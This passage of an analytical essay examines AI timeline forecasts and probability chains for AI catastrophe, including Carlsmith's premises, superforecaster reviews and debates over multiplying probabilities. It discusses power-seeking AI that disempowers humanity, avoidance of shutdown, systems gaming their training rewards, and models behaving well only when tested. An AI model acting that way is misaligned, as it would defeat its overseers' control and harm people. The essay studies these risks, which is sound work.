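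That revenue also matters for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought investors might refuse to pay for enough factories if the return was uncertain. The return is less uncertain now than it was in 2023, but it is still not assured. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October report that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion below earlier projections. It is still unclear whether 46% is the right estimate, because that depends on how much computation the finished AI will need.

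The question of robots also remains open, because skill at proofs and programming is poor evidence of skill at physical tasks. Sanders's test is still useful here. If robot bodies were good and cheap enough, companies would already employ people to operate them remotely. The estimate for learning speed depends on the same physical tasks.

AI progress was speeding up in autumn 2026, so regulation, war, pandemic and depression had not derailed it. This barely changes the estimates. If the 30% risk from war is spread evenly over twenty years, three and a half years without a derailment raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to about 75%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected the risks of war and regulation to grow as AI became more powerful, so most of the danger they described would still be ahead.

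A forecaster who treats the algorithms, the learning and the cost as certain, and keeps the other seven estimates, gets 10%. Those three are the steps where AI has surprised people most, and treating them as certain raises the forecast about 25-fold. To go above 10%, the forecaster would have to change their mind about robots, factories or politics, or about the structure of the forecast.

2043 is still sixteen years away, and the outcome may not do much to show which forecast was better. The contest's judges had put the chance of transformative AGI by then at about 10% to 45%. If it hasn't arrived by 2043, that result will be only 1.8 times as likely under a forecast of 0.4% as under one of 45%. If it has arrived, that will be strong evidence against the 0.4% forecast.

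### The shorter chain to automated research

An AI that does the work of AI researchers needs the ability to do every part of the job, enough computing power to run, and a company that is free to build it. It doesn't need robots, and it doesn't have to be cheap enough to replace a shop assistant.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a search for signs of such automation at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. The team found no obvious bottleneck that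 would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also have to take much of the estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

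Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without its AI ones. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

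They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

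The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because all four rest largely on evidence about one company, and the straight-line method is a simplified version of the full model. If Anthropic's staff overrate their own speed-up, or METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, though Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead include regulation in their chain. If a slowdown had a 25% chance of happening and would rule out the outcome, a 60% forecast that assumes no slowdown would become 45% overall. Anyone comparing the two forecasts should include the same risks in both.

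### Whether earlier forecasts were too slow or too fast

AI's abilities have improved faster than most of the recent forecasts predicted. Todd checked several, including ones that he and others made on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
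| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long a person needs | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

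Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

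This is the reverse of the usual error for space missions and fusion. Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast a rate between the new trend and the older, slower one. He also misread the test scores, overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The structure of the problem may also matter. Todd names four sources of progress: larger initial training, practice with rewards, more computation per answer, and better software around the model. Each could raise the scores while another stalled, just as there are many separate ways to make a solar panel cheaper.

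The record covers only eighteen months, and a few strong models account for most of the misses, so the rows are not independent tests of the forecasters. Forecasts of what AI can do were too slow, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also forecasting economic effects rather than capabilities.

The AI Futures Project's record is more mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

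The group's dates have moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR's report came out less than three months later. The forecasters calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, but even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or their ranges were much too narrow, and either would be a good reason to put wider ranges around the new dates than the four methods suggest.

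### Weak links

The best remaining argument for a long chain is about tasks rather than inventions. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, in which making a product takes many tasks and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Charles Jones, another economist, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If AI does most tasks very well but a few badly or not at all, those few limit how much the economy can produce.

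Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 50 go to writing code and 50 to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and checking results. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so the team works only twice as fast. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is:

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
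|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic. If non-coding work took half of researchers' time and were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double their useful output. Other companies seem to be hitting such a limit. AI Forecast Ledger quotes an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review "absorbed" the gains from AI coding agents, so companies had more code but no more finished software.

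The usual reply is that the limit is rarely strict, because people rearrange their work around whatever has become easy. For example, a team that can produce code with almost no effort can write more automatic checks and spend less time on review, or run more small experiments to make up for weaker hunches. How much this helps is an empirical question, and Anthropic is the best-studied case.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much faster the researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

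1. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four with no extra growth in computing power, software has to contribute three. Cotra's range for the increase in software progress is two- to threefold.
2. Software progress depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much research labor. A twofold to threefold increase takes four to nine times as much.
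3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. Both figures are uncertain, though. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa guessed that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as fast for research and development as a whole to double. The same note lists reasons counts of AI-written code can mislead, such as wordy programs and low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

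If Cotra is right, weak links clearly slow progress, because researchers who are ten times as fast produce only twice as much of it. But if half the work had a strict limit, researchers could not have become ten times as productive, however fast AI wrote code. Cotra's square root implies steeply diminishing returns without a ceiling, so a further hundredfold increase in research labor would still make software progress ten times as fast before the easy ideas ran out.

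AI can also take over the weak links. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the ceiling on gains from 10 times to 100, so the last few tasks matter more than all the earlier ones. Even if weak links strictly limit the gains, a forecaster should therefore expect years of modest effects and then a sudden acceleration. AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, which fits this pattern but also fits a future in which the hardest tasks remain too hard to automate for decades.

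Which tasks are hardest depends on the target. For automated AI research, the hardest are probably choosing what to investigate and waiting for experiments, and METR saw nothing there that would stop the acceleration within a year. For transformative AGI in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's sense, they include plumbing, nursing and teaching children to swim. Sanders gave the last as an example of a job he struggled to imagine an AI learning by trial and error. He thought AI might get around this problem by first becoming excellent at AI research and then using what it has learned to master the other jobs.

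## AI catastrophe as a chain of premises

A forecast of AI catastrophe needs more steps than a forecast of powerful AI, because powerful AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) reduces the argument for catastrophe to six premises and assigns a probability to each. Most later attempts to estimate the risk by multiplying probabilities start from these premises.

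### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and considers one misaligned if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

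| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Progress could take longer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized tools that don't plan might do most jobs |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training might remove most power-seeking, and tests might reveal the rest |
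| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents might make people act first |
| 5. Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | People might still regain control |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The product is about 5%. Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage is the product of the first four figures, about 14%, not the 65% given for premise 4. Carlsmith writes that premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people in such a world are probably building unsafe systems that they are tempted to use. Premise 5 is a much bigger step than it may seem from the dollar figure, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

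Premise 6 is partly an ethical judgment. Someone could accept that AI will permanently take control from humanity and still deny that this would be a catastrophe, for example because the AI systems might be conscious and live well. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. A version of the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gave about 5%, though he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. With low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treats the product as a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being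 true. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, even if it looked unattractive to use.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Increases of at most 12 percentage points in the individual estimates would be enough, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10%.

### The superforecasters' review

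Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. for superforecasters to review his report. The panel, which included some AI experts, first made forecasts individually, then discussed them on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own. Everyone could update their forecasts in a final round in May 2023. The table gives the panel's median final forecast for each premise and the running product.

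| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The final products differ by a factor of about 25, and premise 5 alone contributes a factor of eight. Premise 6 contributes a factor of more than two, but it is an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives no special authority. If the superforecasters had assigned 95% to premise 6, their product would be 0.5%.

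Their median for the whole argument, however, was 1%, five times the product of their medians. In response to two separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%.

The 2.4% and the 1% are compatible because the question behind the 2.4% covers another 130 years and doesn't require the six premises. But quoting only the 1% leaves out more than half of the risk the same panel estimated over the longer period. It is harder to explain why the panel gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance and AGI only 40%. The definitions differ, but perhaps not enough to justify the gap.

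The review changed Carlsmith's mind only a little. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and superforecasters have no established record on questions this distant. Todd found that they have since underestimated AI progress, but that bears more on premise 1 than on whether people could contain a dangerous system.

### Medians and products

One would expect a gap like the one between 0.2% and 1% if the superforecasters had committed the multiple-stage fallacy and then answered more sensibly when they considered the outcome as a whole. Someone who knew nothing about AI and picked each of the six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% would get a product of 1.6% on average.

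The gap could also arise without anybody making a mistake, because the 0.2% is a product of medians and need not match any one person's forecast. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 20% and 80%, another 80% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median is 20% for each premise, so the product of the medians is 4%. Their individual products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%, four times as high.

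Real estimates can produce a gap in the other direction. Twelve other people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, had reviewed Carlsmith's report separately, and nine of them gave a probability for every premise. Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise gives 9.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own probabilities and then taking the median of the nine results gives 3.5%.

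A proper test of the multiple-stage fallacy would compare the product of each person's premise probabilities with the same person's direct estimate of the overall risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve reviewers, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. He worried about the fallacy, so he may have been correcting for it, or counting catastrophes that the premises leave out. The superforecasters' survey included a question about whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating directly. The individual answers to that question are much better evidence about the fallacy than the fivefold gap between the medians.

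### Correlated reviewers

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 77%. Nate Soares gave the highest estimate and also objected to the framing, because he thinks it is survival that requires many things to go right.

Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about others. Among the ten who gave separate figures for the first five premises, estimates for premises 3 and 5 correlate at 0.81, and estimates for premises 2 and 4 correlate at 0.64. For example, a reviewer who expects sudden jumps in AI's abilities has a reason to think both that alignment is hard and that an AI could take over before anyone stops it. A reviewer who thinks people usually put profit before caution will tend to give high figures for both the premise about incentives and the premise about damage.

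Not all of the correlations are positive. The estimates for premises 1 and 2 correlate at −0.44, so reviewers who thought APS systems more likely to be feasible tended to see weaker incentives to build them. The blogger who first pointed out the generally positive correlations warned readers to put almost no trust in them. There are very few reviewers, the correlations are not independent, and the calculation left out one reviewer and filled in missing figures for another.

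Even a strong correlation between a reviewer's figures for different premises wouldn't show that the reviewer had conditioned badly, since a consistent pessimist should give high figures throughout. The correlation does matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises 20%, another gives each 90%, and the reader trusts them equally. Averaging their figures premise by premise gives 55% each time and a product of 2.8%, while averaging their final answers gives 27%.

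The second figure is correct if one of the two reviewers is right about every premise, because each premise that comes true then makes it more likely that the pessimist is the one who is right.

### Drawing the premises at random

A health economist's entry in an AI essay contest used the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to alien civilizations. It started from a survey of 42 readers of three online forums. They estimated the probabilities of premises like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI, setting no deadline, and excluding catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Combining their answers for each premise and multiplying the results gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

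A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. One very low answer makes a product tiny even if the answers to the other premises are high.

The essay's headline risk estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. The calculation converts each of the 5,000 products into odds, multiplies them together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. This method gives great weight to very small probabilities, and the simple average of the same products was 9.6%.

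The simple average is the right figure for a bet. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that never lands heads. The fair probability of heads is 45%, but the geometric mean of the odds is zero. Alien civilizations could have arisen around any of 100 billion stars, but humanity will go through the arrival of AGI only once, so the spread by itself doesn't lower the risk. The 1.6% describes a typical draw, and most of the risk comes from the few draws with very high products.

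Drawing each answer from a different person also treats the premises as independent, which separates the answers of people who are consistently pessimistic. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the simple average from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. A companion essay changed the model's structure to allow alignment and catastrophe to happen in either order, which cut the estimated risk by about a third.

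The survey is more useful for locating the disagreement. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert put the chance that a misbehaving AI would escape human control at about 75%, while the whole group put it at about 50%. This was the only major difference between the two groups' estimates. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree most on this question. Studying whether people could contain such a system would therefore probably resolve more of the disagreement than refining the estimate for incentives.

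### Doubts about power-seeking

Another way to challenge a chain is to attack a single link. The usual case for premises 3 and 4 relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the chain needs this idea in a much stronger form than anyone has defended. The paper separates three claims:

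- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- Many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI would disempower everyone only if it cared very little about such things or cared enormously about something else.

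One defense of the stronger claim is that training often produces the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of the top of a red toy brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red brick on its end. Another system was supposed to learn to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but points out that these systems were very simple and that a slightly wrong goal need not be catastrophic. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned. He adds that language models understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave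 sensible reasons.

This is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because a model can give the right answer without acting on it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that training an AI to behave well when it knows it is being tested isn't much better than training it to promise never to kill anyone.

The other defense is mathematical. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and stay forever in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two places. Four of them put the highest reward in the room, so most favor avoiding shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result in 2021. They suggested that capable agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

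Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown, or keeping options open, is far from disempowering humanity. Second, a real agent acts on the values it has, so counting what it would do under shuffled rewards is little help in predicting its behavior. Third, Thorstad imagines a place called Dreamland, which has a huge number of connected states and no exit, and where the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland has more states than the room, so the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favor going there. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to remove. If they would stay away because they see that all the states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to their behavior.

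These are good objections to treating the theorem as a forecast. They show that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, but not that it won't happen. Carlsmith never treated it as established, and gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%. Premise 4 also requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of agents. If companies run thousands of different systems, a few that seek power could do a lot of damage, though defeating both humanity and all the other systems would be harder.

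As one of the twelve reviewers, he had given premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, and his estimates for all the premises multiplied to 0.00002%. If both were 40%, as in Carlsmith's report, his other estimates would give 0.7%. His total is therefore so low almost entirely because of these two premises, which a critic can examine directly. Justifying such low figures would take strong evidence against the premises, not just gaps in the arguments for them.

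### Five stages to 2.6%

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog answered with five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the earlier ones failing:

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
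|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods do | 70% | 8.1% |
| After an alarming near miss, people shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each estimate explicitly assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. The review contrasts this with Silver's forecast. If Trump had survived three stages, he would probably have survived the rest, but a misaligned AI could still give itself away or fail.

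Harms replied that saying "conditional" is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had also defended the total by taking an "outside view" of each stage, arguing that general uncertainty about such questions justified a cautious figure each time. To show the danger of this approach, Harms imagined someone who splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% sounds reasonable for a distant year. The chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of doom is about 63%.

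It is a mistake to assume the same annual risk of catastrophe for every year when the true risk is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 2% risk of catastrophe every year. The risk in the first year, 2026, is 1%. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that superintelligence is safe, so after 67 such years, the risk in 2093 is only 0.4%. The risk over the century is 43%, whereas applying the first year's 1% to every year would give 63%.

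The example shows that cautious-sounding probabilities can combine into a very confident conclusion, and that this can make doom look too likely as easily as too unlikely. It doesn't show that the 2.6% estimate is wrong, because Bentham's Bulldog used five stages, not a hundred, gave them different probabilities, and offered separate reasons for each.

Harms's stronger objection concerns those reasons. Several of the methods cited as improvements in alignment, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, are part of the ordinary training that the previous stage assumed had failed. Together, the two stages give a 91% chance of solving alignment. If the second adds nothing new, the final risk is 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

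Part of the reply rested on a misreading. Bentham's Bulldog had written "RLHF", which usually means training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Harms objected that developers might not use that technique for superintelligence. In a later version, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he confirmed that the term meant current alignment methods in general. This weakens the objection about the technique but strengthens the one about double counting, because including more methods in the ordinary training stage leaves fewer for the next stage.

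Harms lists five things that must happen for a near miss to lead to a lasting ban: the AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, join forces, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less forever. At 80% each, a figure he borrows from Bentham's Bulldog, the chance of all five is 33% instead of 60%. Combined with the correction for double counting, this would raise the risk to about 15%. But here Harms does what he criticizes, splitting one stage into several and giving each a convenient number. A serious enough disaster could make all five much more likely at once.

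The two sides are also partly forecasting different things. The book's forecast assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, but two of the five ways out involve people never building it or shutting it down. Without those two, the blogger's figures give a 7.2% risk. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the risk at about 99% if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough. The closest comparison also leaves out better alignment methods, which raises the blogger's figure to 24%. Most of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about whether ordinary training works, which can't be settled by a rule about multiplying probabilities.

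The 2.6% also covers only the risk from misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. This makes double counting harder, but it combines alignment, containment and the limits of AI's power into a single probability. A reader who disagreed with that probability would not know which of the three to dispute. Carlsmith had warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on.

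## AI catastrophe as an outcome with many routes

Carlsmith listed six premises that together lead to catastrophe, and Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways to escape it. Both did the same calculation, because "catastrophe needs A and B and C" means the same as "humanity survives if A or B or C does not happen". Calling catastrophe conjunctive, or survival disjunctive, therefore does not show how likely either is.

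If humanity survives only if D, E and F all happen, catastrophe follows when any one of them is missing. With three independent conditions at 50% each, this claim gives an 87.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.5% for the claim that catastrophe itself requires all three conditions. The two claims differ about which conditions are necessary, so neither can be reworded into the other.

Listing the conditions for catastrophe and listing the conditions for survival also give different defaults for a future that nobody planned for. A future in which none of the listed conditions holds counts as survival if catastrophe needs A, B and C, but as catastrophe if survival needs D, E and F. A forecaster has to defend the choice of default and judge how far the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

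### What would have to go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that misaligned AGI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%. He was answering people who thought he expected an elaborate and improbable disaster. In his view disaster is the default, and avoiding it takes about sixteen things going right, in three groups:

- The state of the world has to allow a solution. Some way of using early AGI has to exist that would stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organization has to accept it and have time to carry it out.
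- Researchers have to solve alignment. They have to see every lethal problem coming early enough to fix it, and probably do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organization that builds AGI has to behave well. Its managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and its staff have to keep the technology from leaking.

If survival depended on meeting sixteen independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 3%. Soares doesn't multiply the probabilities this way, because he accepts that the requirements are correlated through general human competence. A civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. Listing more problems therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

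Multiplying the probabilities of separate requirements can give a badly wrong answer when they all depend on a shared factor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will handle AGI competently. If they do, each of sixteen requirements has a 97% chance of being met, and if they don't, each has a 50% chance. The overall chance for any one requirement is then about 55%, and multiplying that by itself sixteen times gives about a 1 in 16,000 chance that all are met. The correct figure is about 6%, almost all of it from the case where people are competent. Adding a few more requirements would hardly change that figure, but doubling the chance of competence would double it.

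Soares's forecast therefore rests mainly on his judgment that people will not handle AGI much better than they handle other dangers. He bases this judgment largely on the US government's response to Covid. He made a similar case in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, predicting that even a pandemic costing $10 trillion would not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

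Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people could easily lead to research bans, and to threats to bomb countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but doubted it would happen, because he expected few AI systems to be able to do that much damage without being able to kill everyone.

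The sixteen requirements are not all necessary either. Soares notes that a good enough technical solution could make up for poor management or weak international coordination. People might also avoid the alignment problem, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI.

### Soares's objection to Carlsmith's framing

Soares suspects that Carlsmith commits the multiple-stage fallacy and that the number of premises largely determines the answer. If each premise has a 50% probability, six premises yield 1.6% and three yield 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick estimates were 69% with six premises and 77% with three, and he suspects both are too low for the same reason.

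Carlsmith had tried restating his argument in terms of survival. Soares replied that this didn't help because the restated argument was disjunctive and only turned a 5% chance of catastrophe into a 95% chance of survival. He recommended building a separate chain for survival and trying to reconcile it with the original argument. His example had three links: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. If someone gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%.

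Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with only fifteen years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 40% chance when at least one is missing, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 53.5% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4).

Soares and Carlsmith are each right about the other's chain. Soares's proposed remedy has the same bias as Carlsmith's argument, but in the opposite direction, so it is best used as a check. A forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe from one chain and 22.5% for survival from the other has 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for, and has to work out which chain contains an unnecessary link or a bad estimate.

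Carlsmith also thinks some arguments are inherently more conjunctive than others. To assess a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, he would multiply the probabilities of the events. He thinks an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least two or three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail to cope. Where a common cause links the premises, he would make it a separate premise. He suggests very fast improvement in AI and general incompetence in society as possible common causes. But he sees no such link between how hard alignment is and how soon AGI arrives, except that the same thinkers may be right or wrong about both.

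### One dangerous project or many

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought that asking how a catastrophe would happen led readers to underestimate the risk. He wanted people to think about AI as players think about a strategy board game, by looking for positions from which they are very likely to win. Avoiding one disaster leaves humanity exposed to the next, so lasting safety requires a state in which nobody, anywhere, goes on to deploy an AI that takes over. He suspected that readers of the six premises pictured one particular AI system and forgot how many companies and governments could build another.

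Carlsmith agreed that reaching a good long-term future is important, but he resisted making it the target because his report would then have had to cover misuse, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk from AI by any route at 35% to 40%.

Suppose each year carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 4% chance of reaching lasting safety, until one happens. Catastrophe comes first in 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of cases. If the yearly chance of reaching safety is only 1%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 50%, even though the yearly risk is still 1%.

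One blogger treated the risk as conjunctive for a single AGI project and disjunctive across all projects. For one project to cause a catastrophe, its AI must have a reason to seek power, its developers must fail to align it, it must gain access to the outside world, and it must be strong enough to win. For the first project, the blogger gave these conditions probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, which multiply to about 5%, but put the risk from all projects at about 25%.

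If later projects were independent and equally risky, the total risk would pass 25% at the sixth project and reach 93% by the fiftieth. The blogger's lower figure assumes that developers get better at alignment with practice, and that the projects' outcomes are highly correlated. If alignment is easy, most developers will probably manage it. As with the twenty deep-heat companies that depended on one electricity price, a common cause makes it less likely that at least one project produces the outcome.

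### Each route needs its own evidence

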